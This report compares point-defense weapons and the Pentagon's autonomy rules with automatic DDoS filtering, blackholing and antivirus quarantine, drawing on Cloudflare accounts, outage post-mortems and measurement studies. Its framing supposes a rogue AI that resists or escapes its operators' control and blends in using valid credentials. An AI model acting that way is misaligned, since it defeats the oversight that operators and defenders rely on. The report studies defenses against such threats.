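# Automatic DDoS filtering, antivirus quarantine and email filtering as cyber counterparts of point defense

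## Point defense, and what would count as its equivalent in software

Point defense protects a single ship, base or small area by shooting down incoming missiles, rockets or shells at short range. The projectiles arrive within seconds, so many point defense systems can fire without a person approving each shot. Some computer security works similarly. Network operators drop floods of attack traffic, antivirus programs quarantine suspect files, and mail services divert messages, all without a person approving each action.

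People let mail filters act automatically but still hesitate over other automatic responses, such as software that cuts a suspect computer off from its network. This hesitation matters more if the attacker may be a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not authorize and that resists or escapes their control. Such a system could act faster than any human defender. Whether defenders should let software respond to it without human approval depends partly on why automatic fire and automatic filtering became acceptable where they did.

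### How point defense works

Phalanx, which the US Navy has deployed since 1980, is a radar-guided Gatling gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second. One radar searches the sky around the ship. When it picks up an object, a computer works out the object's range, speed and heading and compares them with preset limits. An object flying fast and straight at the ship counts as a threat. While the gun fires, a tracking radar follows the target and measures the gap between it and the bullets so that the computer can correct the aim. The gun stops firing when the target breaks up or no longer threatens the ship. The computer classifies objects by their motion and cannot by itself tell friend from foe.

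Israel's Iron Dome defends a larger area, up to the size of a city, and uses interceptor missiles instead of bullets. Its radar detects a rocket soon after launch, and a computer uses the flight path to predict where it will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery lets it fall. If it is heading for a town or a base, the battery launches an interceptor, which steers itself close to the rocket and explodes. This classification depends only on where the rocket will land, not on who fired it or why.

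The main argument for automatic fire is that operators have too little time. An anti-ship missile skimming the waves at 300 meters a second comes over a ship's radar horizon at perhaps 27 kilometers, about 90 seconds before it hits. Longer-range defenses use up much of that time. Phalanx covers roughly the last two kilometers, which the missile crosses in under seven seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to judge each track might manage one missile, but would be too slow for the other three if four arrived together.

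However, a person normally controls Phalanx directly, writes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The operator switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a human can track and engage. Navy ships have used Phalanx in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

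### The Pentagon's rule, and its silence on software

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) makes an exception for this kind of automation. It requires most new autonomous weapons to pass two rounds of approval by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding, but exempts several categories. One is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" that engage "materiel targets" (objects, not people), when used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time to deliberate, and a saturation attack sends more projectiles than the defenders can deal with one at a time.

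The exemption has expanded since 2012. In that year's version, the U.S. Department of Defense exempted "human-supervised" systems, but only for defending crewed platforms and installations, and it ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version allows networked defense, in which the weapon does not have to be at the installation it protects, and adds a separate exemption for systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

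These weapons are exempt only from the senior review. They still need realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. They must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator for further input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A system that changes after fielding, for instance through machine learning, must be tested again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). According to Horowitz, the exemption exists because such defenses have been around for decades and ordinary reviews already keep them safe enough.

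The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which come first on its list of exclusions. Neither a filter on a military network nor an automated tool for breaking into someone else's network therefore needs approval under this policy. Because the most explicit official statement of when a machine may defend without human approval does not cover networks, the reasons for accepting automation there have to come from practice.

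The directive may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published the week of the deadline, still described the update as forthcoming, and no revised text seems to be public as of early December 2026. This report therefore uses the January 2023 wording, with some caution. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable within a week of the order. In a letter to the Secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke such incidents.

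### Who decides, and when

A person can stand in three different relations to an automatic defense.

- **Per-incident approval:** nothing happens until a person agrees to the particular action. In military usage this is a human "in the loop", and the weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected.
- **Supervision with a veto:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is a human "on the loop".
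- **Standing authorization:** a person gives permission in advance for the system to act whenever an event meets set criteria. Nobody has to be watching when it does. Another name for this is pre-delegation.

Real systems combine standing authorization with a veto. When a Phalanx operator turns on automatic mode, the gun is authorized to fire at whatever meets its criteria, but the operator can still stop it. The veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. A burst of five seconds or less ends before most people could judge whether it was a mistake, so in practice the operator can veto only the next burst.

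Confusion about which arrangement the rules require is common, even among people who apply them. In 2021, an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes the colonel in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* and calls this "simply wrong". The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz stresses that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. A person can exercise that judgment beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a human has to assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

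Horowitz would drop the language of loops because it suggests continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, prefers the phrase "meaningful human control". The US government has consistently opposed it, arguing that many existing guided weapons would not meet that standard. Horowitz helped to write the policy and has an interest in defending it, but the point about timing is sound. For decades, people launching radar-guided missiles have made the decision before the missile's seeker finds its target.

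Cybersecurity officials have long used the same vocabulary. Breaking Defense reported in 2014 on a conference where Peter Fonash, then chief technology officer of the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity branch, put automated decisions and responses at the top of a list of wanted technologies. Fonash wanted software to detect a threat, choose a response and carry it out at the speed of the attacking malware, while a human "on the loop" watched. At the same event, the Pentagon's Richard Hale gave complexity as another reason for automation. Some Pentagon firewalls had hundreds of thousands of rules, more than any analyst could keep in mind.

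Under standing authorization, people influence how a system treats each target through work they do before or after it acts. Analysts at the company that makes a mail filter write signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious messages. An administrator chooses the score above which a message goes to the junk folder. When users find an invoice in that folder, they pull it out and complain, and somebody changes a rule. Nobody rules on an individual message before the filter moves it. For Phalanx, the equivalent people are the engineers who set the limits on speed and heading, the testers, the commander who authorizes its use and the operator who turns the switch.

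Moving the human work in this way can leave mistakes uncorrected, because whoever writes a rule cannot foresee every case that will meet its criteria, and a later review can fix only the mistakes that somebody notices.

### Measuring the errors

An automatic defense can produce false positives, where it treats a harmless packet, file, message or user as hostile, and false negatives, where it lets a hostile one through. Most systems compute a score and act when it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks usually also catches more harmless traffic.

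Suppose that a scanner checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Scanner flags | Scanner lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The base rate, the share of all items that are hostile, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the scanner wrongly flags, is 99 in 9,900, also 1%. The scanner misses five hostile items (false negatives). Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 95 in 194, or 49%, so about half of its alarms are false even though it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless items.

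The reason is that harmless files are so numerous. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of hostile items that the system detects and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For the same scanner, with *d* at 95% and *f* at 1%, precision depends on the share of files that are malicious. If half of all files are malicious, precision rises to 99%. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, precision falls below 1%, and the scanner quarantines more than a hundred harmless files for each malicious one. Readers can therefore infer little from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" about how often an alarm is right, unless the vendor also states the base rate.

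The formula also shows why it matters when navies turn on automatic fire. If an operator turns it on only when missiles are inbound, an unusually large share of the fast objects heading for the ship are hostile, and this higher base rate increases precision. An antivirus program, by contrast, checks files all day on machines where nearly everything is harmless, so it needs a false-positive rate far below 1% to be tolerable. How far below depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

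### The question for software

Three software defenses already act on standing authorization, without approval for each incident, across much of the internet: filtering of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, antivirus quarantine and email filtering. In a DDoS attack, many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working for its users. Antivirus quarantine moves a suspect file to where it can do no harm but its owner can still restore it. What made it acceptable for these defenses to act without case-by-case approval, and does the same reasoning apply to a rogue AI?

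Speed did much to justify Phalanx, but other features could also make a software defense its equivalent. An email can wait a minute for a decision, yet no one would propose that a person read every email first. The volume of cases may matter, or how easily software can recognize the threat, or whether someone can undo a mistake. Horowitz's rule of thumb for weapons bears on recognition: the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how an autonomous system could work well without loosening human accountability. Ships and aircraft are easier to define as targets than individual people, and an autonomous tank in varied terrain would be among the hardest systems to build and test. A rocket on a ballistic path is a very clean case. It is much less clear that a rogue AI would be, particularly one that used valid passwords and did things that legitimate users also do.

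A point-defense weapon can kill people when it intercepts the wrong target. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery, a longer-range relative of point-defense systems, mistook a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. By contrast, a network filter that wrongly drops a packet usually causes only a short delay. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and email, the receiving computer acknowledges the data that arrives. If the sender gets no acknowledgment, it resends the missing data, typically within a second or so, and the user may never notice.

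Live voice and video often lack that protection because they travel by protocols that do not resend lost packets. Resending also helps only if the filter lets the next copy through. A rule that matches a legitimate customer's traffic will keep blocking that customer until someone corrects the rule or it expires.

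## Automatic filtering of DDoS floods: how it works and how it fails

A DDoS flood either fills the target's internet connection or keeps its servers so busy that they cannot answer legitimate users. The attacker usually sends it from a botnet, a group of hijacked machines such as home routers and televisions. To keep the target reachable, a defender has to drop the botnet's packets and pass on everyone else's, a process network engineers call scrubbing.

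Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and more than 20% of the web, filters traffic automatically. It has described how it handled two record floods in enough detail to follow the packets step by step.

### One flood from start to finish

In mid-May 2025 an attacker sent 37.4 terabytes of data to a hosting company in 45 seconds. At 7.3 terabits (trillion bits) per second, this was the largest DDoS attack on record at the time, as Yoachimik (2025) reported in *Defending the Internet*, an article on Cloudflare's blog.

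All of the packets went to a single IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. They came from more than 122,000 other addresses in 161 countries, with about half of the traffic from Brazil and Vietnam. They hit nearly 22,000 ports on average, a port being a number that tells the receiving machine which program a packet is for. Blocking one country, sender or port would have removed only part of the flood. Almost all of the packets used UDP, a protocol for sending data without first setting up a connection with the receiver. Voice calls, video meetings and online games use UDP too, so dropping all UDP traffic can cut off legitimate users.

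Cloudflare spread the flood out before filtering it. The company announces the same IP address from all its data centers, an arrangement called anycast, and the internet's routers deliver each packet to the closest one. Traffic from a hijacked router in Brazil therefore usually reaches a data center in or near Brazil. In this attack, 477 data centers in 293 locations received part of the traffic. An even split would have given each about 15 gigabits per second, but the real shares must have varied a lot because two countries sent half the traffic.

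Inside a data center, each server copies a sample of the arriving packets in the kernel, the core of the operating system, at about the earliest point where software can handle a packet. A program on the server called dosd ("denial of service daemon") then looks for header values that many samples share and for other oddities. It uses these to build candidate fingerprints, which are combinations of field values that might identify the attack packets. A fingerprint is a kind of signature, but the software writes it during the attack, so no analyst needs to have seen the pattern before.

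Suppose every packet in a flood goes to one address over UDP, is 1,400 bytes long and carries the same value in one header field. A candidate fingerprint that matches any UDP packet to that address would catch the whole flood, but also the customer's voice calls. A second candidate might also require the length, and a third both the length and the header value. The narrowest candidate that still matches the whole flood would usually drop the fewest legitimate packets.

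The program counts how many samples match each candidate and moves the one with the most matches to the top of its list. Yoachimik says the aim is to match attack traffic "surgically", without affecting legitimate traffic. However, a count of matches alone would always favor the broadest candidate, so the program must also use some other criterion that favors narrow ones, which the article does not explain.

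The filter acts on traffic only after the number of matches passes an activation threshold, which exists to prevent false positives. A higher threshold makes an unusually busy hour less likely to trigger a block, but it also lets a flood run longer before the filter responds.

Once the count passes the threshold, the server turns the fingerprint into a small program that runs in the kernel and drops every matching packet. Each server also sends its leading fingerprints to the others in the same data center and around the world, so that each can use what the others have found. When the attack ends, the rule expires.

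Nobody at Cloudflare approved this rule, and the system did not raise an alert. The engineers who wrote the program and set its thresholds had in effect authorized such rules in advance, much as the operator of a Phalanx gun authorizes it to fire by switching it to automatic.

Later in 2025 Cloudflare faced a flood more than four times as large, which reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds, according to its *500 Tbps of capacity* (2026). The attacker used a botnet called Aisuru-Kimwolf, which included many infected Android televisions. Cloudflare blocked the flood without paging an engineer, who would barely have had time to log in before it ended. It blocked more than 5,000 other attacks the same day.

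According to Cloudflare, each of its servers lists the heaviest sources of traffic it receives and broadcasts the list to the rest of the data center. Because all the servers work from the same data, they reach the same decision about what to drop. A shared database then carries the new rule to every data center within seconds. The drop rules run before any other software processes a packet, including the load balancer that assigns packets to servers. For customers who route a whole network through Cloudflare, another program tracks open TCP connections and drops packets that belong to none of them.

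These programs can only filter packets that the network has room to receive. Cloudflare's connections to other networks have a total capacity of 500 terabits per second, and it normally uses a fraction of that. A company with a ten-gigabit line could run the same software at the edge of its own network and still go offline, because a flood of this size would fill the line and keep most of the packets from reaching the software.

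### How many attacks there are, and how long they last

From July to September, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks (floods of raw packets like the two above), or about 8,200 an hour. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes and 98% stayed below one gigabit per second, which is still enough to overwhelm a typical server or website. Only 251 exceeded one terabit per second, down from 805 in the previous quarter. The company also blocked 14.4 trillion web requests that it classed as parts of attacks.

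The share of DDoS attacks that ended in under ten minutes was 89% in the third quarter of 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025) and 90.6% in the first half of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

These are Cloudflare's own figures about a service it sells, and no outsider has access to the underlying traffic. They also depend on what Cloudflare counts as one attack. If a botnet hits a hosting company with a hundred short bursts, the total could rise by one or by a hundred. Microsoft said its Azure cloud service stopped up to 3,800 attacks a day during the 2024 holiday season, about a fiftieth of Cloudflare's daily average in the third quarter of 2026. The two networks differ in size and customers, the periods are almost two years apart, and the companies may count attacks differently, so the gap is weak evidence of which is attacked more heavily.

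Cloudflare concludes that most attacks end long before a human analyst could see the alert. The ten-minute figure alone does not quite show that, since an analyst on duty could do something useful in eight minutes. But even if people handled only the 4% of attacks that lasted ten minutes or more, they would face about 330 an hour, day and night, on Cloudflare's count. A few attacks leave people plenty of time to think. The longest flood that Cloudflare attributed to Mirai, a family of botnet software, lasted 49.7 hours in August 2026.

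### Scrubbing centers, Flowspec and blackholing

Most network operators cannot use thousands of servers around the world to filter floods, so they use other methods. These differ mainly in how precisely they separate attackers from users.

Many companies pay a protection service to divert their traffic to a scrubbing center, a data center equipped to filter it. The diversion usually works through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. When an attack begins, the protection service announces that it can reach the victim's addresses. Other networks then send the victim's traffic to the scrubbing center, which drops what it classifies as hostile and forwards the rest. This filtering can be as precise as Cloudflare's, but all the traffic takes a detour. If the victim orders the diversion only after an attack has started, a short attack may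 also end before the new route takes effect. Cloudflare emphasizes that it sent none of the 31.4-terabit flood to a central scrubbing center.

An operator can also filter traffic on its own routers with Flowspec, an extension of BGP that distributes firewall rules. A rule might make every router drop UDP packets of a certain length going to a certain address and port. Flowspec can push such a rule across a whole network almost instantly, which is useful during an attack but dangerous if the rule is wrong.

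Blackholing is the crudest method. The operator of the attacked network sends a specially tagged BGP announcement asking neighboring networks or an internet exchange (a site where many networks connect) to discard everything sent to the attacked address. This protects the operator's other customers, whose traffic shares the same cables, but it takes the attacked address completely offline, as the attacker wanted. Because the packets no longer arrive, the operator has to lift the block to find out whether the attack has ended.

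### Two studies of blackholing

Blackholing announcements travel between networks, so outside researchers can observe them, unlike Cloudflare's drop rules. *A First Joint Look at DoS Attacks and BGP Blackholing* (Jonker, Pras and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks with blackholing from March 2015 to March 2018.

The researchers detected attacks in two ways. Some attackers put random false sender addresses on their packets, so the victim's replies go to those addresses. Some of these replies reach a "network telescope", a large block of mostly unused addresses run by the University of California, San Diego. Other attackers send requests to third-party servers in the victim's name, so that the servers flood the victim with their answers. The researchers detected these attacks with 24 decoy servers that posed as suitable third parties. Together the two sources recorded 28 million attacks. To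 find the blocks, the researchers searched public BGP records for the special tags and found 1.3 million blackholing events.

The researchers counted an attack as blackholed if a block covered the target's address and began within 24 hours after the attack started. About 456,000 attacks, or 1.6% of the total, met this test. The block was in place within one minute of the attack's start in 44.4% of these cases, and within ten minutes in 84.2%. The researchers infer that software detected the attacks and requested the blocks. This seems right, since few people could notice a flood, identify the target and send an announcement within a minute.

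Operators were much slower to remove the blocks. In about a quarter of the cases that the decoy servers recorded, the block was still active three hours after the attack ended, and in 3.9% it was still active more than a day after. During that time, the defender's own block kept the address offline. Jonker and colleagues suggest that operators had automated blocking but not unblocking. Cloudflare's rules, by contrast, expire automatically.

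Some very weak attacks also led to blocks. Of the blackholed attacks that the telescope recorded, 13.1% had an estimated strength of 3 megabits per second or less, below the speed of many home connections. The telescope covers 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses, so if it receives one reply per second, the victim is probably sending about 256. If each reply answers one attack packet of 1,500 bytes, the attack's estimated strength is 256 × 1,500 × 8 ≈ 3 million bits per second.

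This figure is a lower bound, because a victim under attack does not answer every packet. The telescope also misses attackers who use their real addresses, so some of these weak attacks may have been the visible part of stronger ones. But in some cases where both of the researchers' sources had recorded an attack on the same target, both parts were weak. So at least some operators probably took an address offline over very little traffic, and an attacker who knew this could provoke a block.

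The study also estimated who might lose service. About 754,000 websites under .com, .net and .org (0.33% of those studied) had addresses inside a blackholed range at some point in the three years. Of these, 87% had no other address that visitors could use. Mail servers were even less likely to have another address, but the harm to email was probably smaller because a sending server usually keeps trying to deliver a message for days.

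In *Down the Black Hole*, Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues (2019) studied the same practice at a large European internet exchange. For 104 days, from September 2018 to January 2019, they recorded every blackholing announcement sent through the exchange's central route server, along with one in every 10,000 packets. An operator who lifts a block to check on an attack and then reinstates it sends several announcements for a single event. The researchers therefore merged announcements less than ten minutes apart, which reduced 400,000 announcements to 34,000 events.

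For each block, the researchers searched the preceding 72 hours of traffic for signs of a flood. They measured five features in each five-minute slot, including the number of packets, senders and ports. A slot counted as anomalous if any feature rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its moving average. Only 27% of the blocks followed an anomaly within ten minutes, and 33% followed one within an hour. For 46% of the blocks, the sample contained no packets to the blocked address in the three days before.

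The two thirds of blocks without a visible attack were not necessarily false positives. An attack might have reached the victim by a route that avoided the exchange, while the victim's operator announced the block everywhere. A small attack could also be missed in a sample of one packet in 10,000, although the researchers calculated that a typical attack of the time should have been visible. And some operators use blackholing for purposes other than stopping floods. But Jonker and colleagues, using entirely different instruments, could match only 27.8% of their 1.3 million blocks to an attack they had observed. These similar results make it likely that a large share of blocks had some cause other than an ongoing flood, although neither study shows how large.

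One cause is forgetfulness. Nawrocki and colleagues classified 13% of the events as probable "zombies", blocks that somebody had set by hand and never removed. Almost no traffic went to the blocked addresses, and some of the blocks lasted for the whole study. If the owner gave one of these addresses to a new customer, the customer's connection would work for some people and fail for others, with no obvious reason. The researchers could not match another 60% of the events to any known use.

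On average, the exchange's members also dropped only half of the packets sent to blackholed addresses. Most blackholing announcements cover a single address, and routers ignore announcements that specific unless their default settings are changed. Of the 100 networks that sent the most traffic to blackholed addresses, 55 ignored the announcements almost entirely and only 32 obeyed them almost entirely. A blackholed customer could therefore lose about half of the legitimate traffic crossing the exchange while still receiving about half of the attack.

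Much of this damage seems to have been avoidable. Where the researchers could see both an anomaly and the traffic during the block, they simulated a narrower filter that dropped only UDP traffic associated with a known list of services that attackers often abuse. It would have removed all the attack traffic in 90% of those cases. The exchange also let operators limit a block to selected neighbors, so that traffic from the others could continue, but they hardly ever did so. The researchers conclude that operators use blackholing mainly to protect their own networks, and care less about whether the victim stays reachable.

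Both data sets ended by January 2019, and practice may have improved since then.

### When the filter mistakes users for attackers

A scrubbing system can harm legitimate users by misclassifying them, even when all its parts work as designed. Misclassification is harder to avoid in floods of web requests than in floods of raw packets, because each web request can look like an ordinary visitor's. The filter therefore has to rely on volume, timing and small technical details.

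A flash crowd is a sudden rush of real visitors, for instance when concert tickets go on sale or a news program mentions a small website. Cloudflare's *Training a million models per day to save customers of all sizes* (2024) describes a system that looks for anomalies to catch new kinds of attacks. Such a system needs a baseline of normal traffic, and a flash crowd departs from that baseline almost by definition.

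Crawlers that collect web pages for AI systems cause a newer version of the problem. Cloudflare reports that AI crawlers and agents now make more than 4% of the requests for web pages on its network, and that visits AI systems make to answer users' questions grew more than 15-fold in 2025. Unlike a browser, which loads a page and stops, a crawler fetches everything the page links to as fast as it can, so its traffic resembles an attack. Cloudflare calls telling crawlers and attacks apart "a real engineering problem". It checks whether a request comes from the published addresses of a known crawler, how the client behaves, and whether it respects the site's robots.txt file, where site owners list what crawlers may fetch.

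The filter also examines how the client sets up encryption. A browser opens a secure connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and each common browser has its own characteristic list and order. If a program identifies itself as Chrome but sends a different list, it is probably not Chrome. The same test could count against a legitimate user who has a rare browser or security software that changes the connection on its way out.

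Many systems limit how many requests may come from one IP address. But a university, a company or a mobile phone provider can put thousands of people behind a single address, and Cloudflare (2024) concedes that such a limit is "a broad brush" that can block legitimate traffic. Yoachimik warns that aggressive limits on UDP packets can do the same.

How often any of this happens is unclear, because none of the operators' accounts of these attacks includes a false-positive rate for scrubbing. Cloudflare publishes the number of attacks it stopped, but not the share of legitimate packets or visitors it blocked in the process.

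Precision would not fill this gap, because almost all traffic during a flood is hostile. Suppose a site that normally receives one gigabit per second of legitimate traffic is hit by a 7.3-terabit flood. If its operator blackholes the address, 99.99% of the dropped traffic is attack traffic, so precision is nearly perfect even though every legitimate user is cut off and the false-positive rate is 100%. Nawrocki and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to measure the collateral damage of blackholing. The damage was a tiny percentage of all traffic only because the attacks were so large, so they counted packets instead.

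Users a filter wrongly blocks may not know why a page failed to load, and the site's owner may see only slightly fewer visitors during an attack. These mistakes therefore probably leave little public evidence.

### When the defense itself breaks

Four large outages left a public record. In each, a measure against attacks or unwanted traffic disrupted service for many people because of a fault in a rule, in the systems that distributed or applied it, or in the return to normal operation. No filter had mistaken those people for attackers.

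In 2013, Cloudflare was a much smaller company than it is now, with 23 data centers, and it used Flowspec to send rules to its routers. When an attacker flooded a customer's DNS servers, which translate domain names into IP addresses, an internal tool analyzed the attack and reported that its packets were between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes long. That was impossible, because Cloudflare's network carried no packets larger than 4,470 bytes, and packets on the internet rarely exceed 1,500. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explains in *Today's Outage Post Mortem* that a member of the operations team still entered a rule to drop packets of the reported length, which was normal practice.

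No packet could match the rule, so it should have done nothing. Instead, the routers that received it ran out of memory and crashed, and Cloudflare went offline along with every site that relied on it. Some routers restarted automatically, took on the entire network's traffic and failed again. Cloudflare could not reach many others remotely, so it had to phone data centers and ask staff to restart them by hand. Full service took about an hour to return.

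A person had to approve the response to each incident before it reached the routers, but still entered a rule for packets longer than the network allowed. Checking a proposed packet length against the network's maximum is easy to automate, and would have caught the error more reliably than a busy engineer in the middle of an attack. Cloudflare later stopped using Flowspec.

**CenturyLink, 2020.** CenturyLink ran one of the largest networks connecting other networks and was a major internet provider for American homes. On August 30, much of its network stopped working for more than four hours, and worldwide internet traffic fell by 3.5%, according to *August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020). CenturyLink blamed an "offending flowspec announcement" in a notice quoted by the network security company Qrator Labs (2020).

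The rule blocked BGP, the protocol routers use to exchange routes. Prince, writing on the day of the outage, guessed that the failure lasted so long because routers kept losing the rule and receiving it again. Flowspec rules are sent over BGP, so a router that applied the rule would lose its BGP connections and, with them, the rule. It would then reconnect, process the waiting updates, receive the rule again and disconnect again.

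Prince also guessed that CenturyLink had been trying to stop an attack. According to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, CenturyLink later told its customers that one of them had asked it to block traffic from a single IP address. CenturyLink mistakenly entered the rule with wildcards, which match any value, instead of that address, and the safeguards that should have rejected the rule failed. The request was routine and no automatic detector seems to have been involved, but an automatic defense that distributes its rules in the same way could do the same damage.

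By June 2024, Cloudflare was introducing a method meant to reduce false positives when filtering web floods. When a request looked suspicious, the system checked whether the visitor's browser held a valid cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser. It blocked the request if there was no valid cookie. Otherwise, it let the visitor continue but limited the number of requests per cookie, so that a person wrongly suspected could still use the site.

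On June 20 engineers activated a rule that used this method, first in a few data centers and within three hours everywhere. The rule worked as intended, but it exposed an old bug. Two parts of the software checked cookies in slightly different ways, and their results could differ if a browser sent a mixture of valid and invalid cookies. One function then called itself repeatedly. Many programming languages stop such a loop after a certain number of calls, but the language Cloudflare used allows this type of call to repeat forever. The affected process used all the computing power available to it and never handled another request.

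Each server had dozens of these processes, so losing one hardly mattered. However, Cloudflare's load balancing spread the problem. As servers slowed down, it moved their traffic to healthier ones, including the requests that triggered the bug. As data centers slowed down, another system moved their traffic to other data centers in the same way. Within about 20 minutes, Cloudflare had lost a tenth of its capacity in Western Europe. The system that moved traffic between data centers then hit a different bug, and for a while it did not send traffic back to the data centers that engineers had repaired.

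At the peak, the stuck processes caused 2.1% of web requests to fail. Together with an unrelated congestion problem earlier that evening, the disruption lasted 114 minutes. Monitoring software raised an alert 17 minutes after the first process got stuck. People needed another 85 minutes to identify the new rule as the likely cause, partly because the earlier congestion misled them. The gradual rollout did not catch the bug because no browser triggered it until 41 minutes after the rule had gone live worldwide.

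On July 30, 2024, a DDoS attack preceded almost eight hours of trouble for Microsoft Azure and some Microsoft 365 services. The outage affected water utilities, courts and banks, according to a BBC report cited by SecurityWeek. Microsoft first said that an error in its defenses had amplified the attack, but two days later it gave a different account, which Help Net Security (2024) summarized.

In the revised version, the defense diverted the traffic through Microsoft's protection system and stopped the flood. Problems began when Microsoft tried to return the traffic to its usual path. A local power failure at one site in Europe prevented the routes there from updating, so European traffic kept flowing through the protection system. Microsoft said this alone would have been harmless. But an unrelated configuration error, unnoticed until then, sent traffic from outside Europe to the same place.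 The resulting congestion slowed or broke connections in several regions.

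## Antivirus quarantine and its false alarms

Antivirus quarantine lasts longer than a drop rule in a DDoS filter, which usually ends with the flood. A quarantined file stays there until someone restores it, and if Windows needs that file to start, the computer may stop working. Despite this risk, antivirus programs quarantine files without asking the user on most of the world's Windows computers. Independent laboratories test these programs on harmless files as well as malicious ones, so there are published figures on their errors. There are no such public figures for DDoS filtering.

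### From a downloaded file to quarantine

Suppose someone downloads a new program for renaming photos and runs it. Antivirus products differ in the order of their checks and run some of them at the same time, but they typically start with the file's hash, a short number computed from its entire contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash. The software looks it up in a list of known malicious files and an allow-list of known clean ones. Most files on a computer belong to Windows or popular programs, so this step settles most cases immediately. According to *Endurance Test* (2016), by the German testing institute AV-TEST, it is also why known files rarely cause false alarms. The photo program is new, so it is on neither list.

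Next the software searches the file for signatures. The first antivirus products had a separate definition for each virus and made few false alarms, according to *Spotlight on security*, an article by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives. Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which change part of their own code to avoid a match. Vendors then wrote generic signatures, which match the unchanging code that a family of viruses shares. A generic signature can catch a variant that no analyst has seen, but it can also match a harmless program that contains similar code.

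If no signature matches, the software estimates how closely the file resembles malware. It may consider whether the code is compressed, which Windows functions it calls and whether a known developer has signed it. A machine-learning model or hand-written rules (heuristics) turn these features into a score, which the software compares with its threshold. A harmless photo program that is compressed and unsigned could get a high score. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, made 27 false alarms in AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025). In 25 of them, the detection name ended in "!ml", Microsoft's suffix for machine learning.

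The software can also look up the file's reputation on the vendor's servers, including whether anyone has reported it, how old it is and how many other computers have it. Defender can hold an unknown file for up to ten seconds by default while it waits for an answer. A file that nobody else has is more suspicious than one on three million computers. This puts small developers at a disadvantage, because each new version of their software starts out with no reputation. But the servers prevent some false alarms, since they hold larger allow-lists than a single computer does.

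If the photo program passes all these checks, it starts, and the antivirus software monitors its behavior. Changing several hundred files in a minute is normal both for a program that renames photos and for ransomware, which encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment. According to AV-Comparatives, a strict behavior monitor may block legitimate encryption tools and system-restore functions. Because the program has already acted by this stage, the antivirus software may have to reverse its changes as well as stop it.

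AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows roughly how much the later stages contribute. Defender's scans detected 89.2% of 10,000 malicious files offline and 98.1% with access to Microsoft's servers. The testers then ran the remaining 190 or so files, and Defender stopped all but seven. Panda, a competing product, detected 56.1% offline and 88.2% online, but protected the computer in 99.17% of cases.

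### What quarantine can and cannot undo

Once antivirus software classifies a file as malicious, it can block the file from opening, delete it or quarantine it. To quarantine a file, the software moves it to a protected folder, usually in an encoded form that cannot run, and records its original location so that the owner or an administrator can restore it.

Restoring a quarantined file does not always undo the damage. If the antivirus software stopped a program while it was saving a database, the database may be damaged. Quarantining a malicious file that has already run for a minute also does not recover any passwords it sent to the attacker. The worst case is the removal of a file that the running system needs, which can break the network connection needed to receive a correction, or prevent Windows from starting, so that nobody can open the quarantine folder in the usual way.

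Someone also has to establish that the file is harmless, and quarantine can make this harder. *Official route to request Defender detection review when the affected EXE remains quarantined*, a post on Microsoft's forum by a developer using the name VectorRoute (2026), describes such a case. Defender had quarantined two newly compiled programs as a trojan (malware that poses as a legitimate program), although it had passed other builds. Microsoft's website for disputed detections required a copy of the file, but the copies were in quarantine, and the developer had not recorded their hashes. Restoring the files to submit them carried some risk, because the developer could not rule out that they were infected.

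### From asking to acting

Early antivirus programs commonly showed a warning and asked the user whether to clean, delete or ignore the file. Microsoft Security Essentials, released in 2009, also displayed an alert, but took its default action if the user didn't answer within ten minutes. Its successor, Defender, normally quarantines a serious threat before notifying the user.

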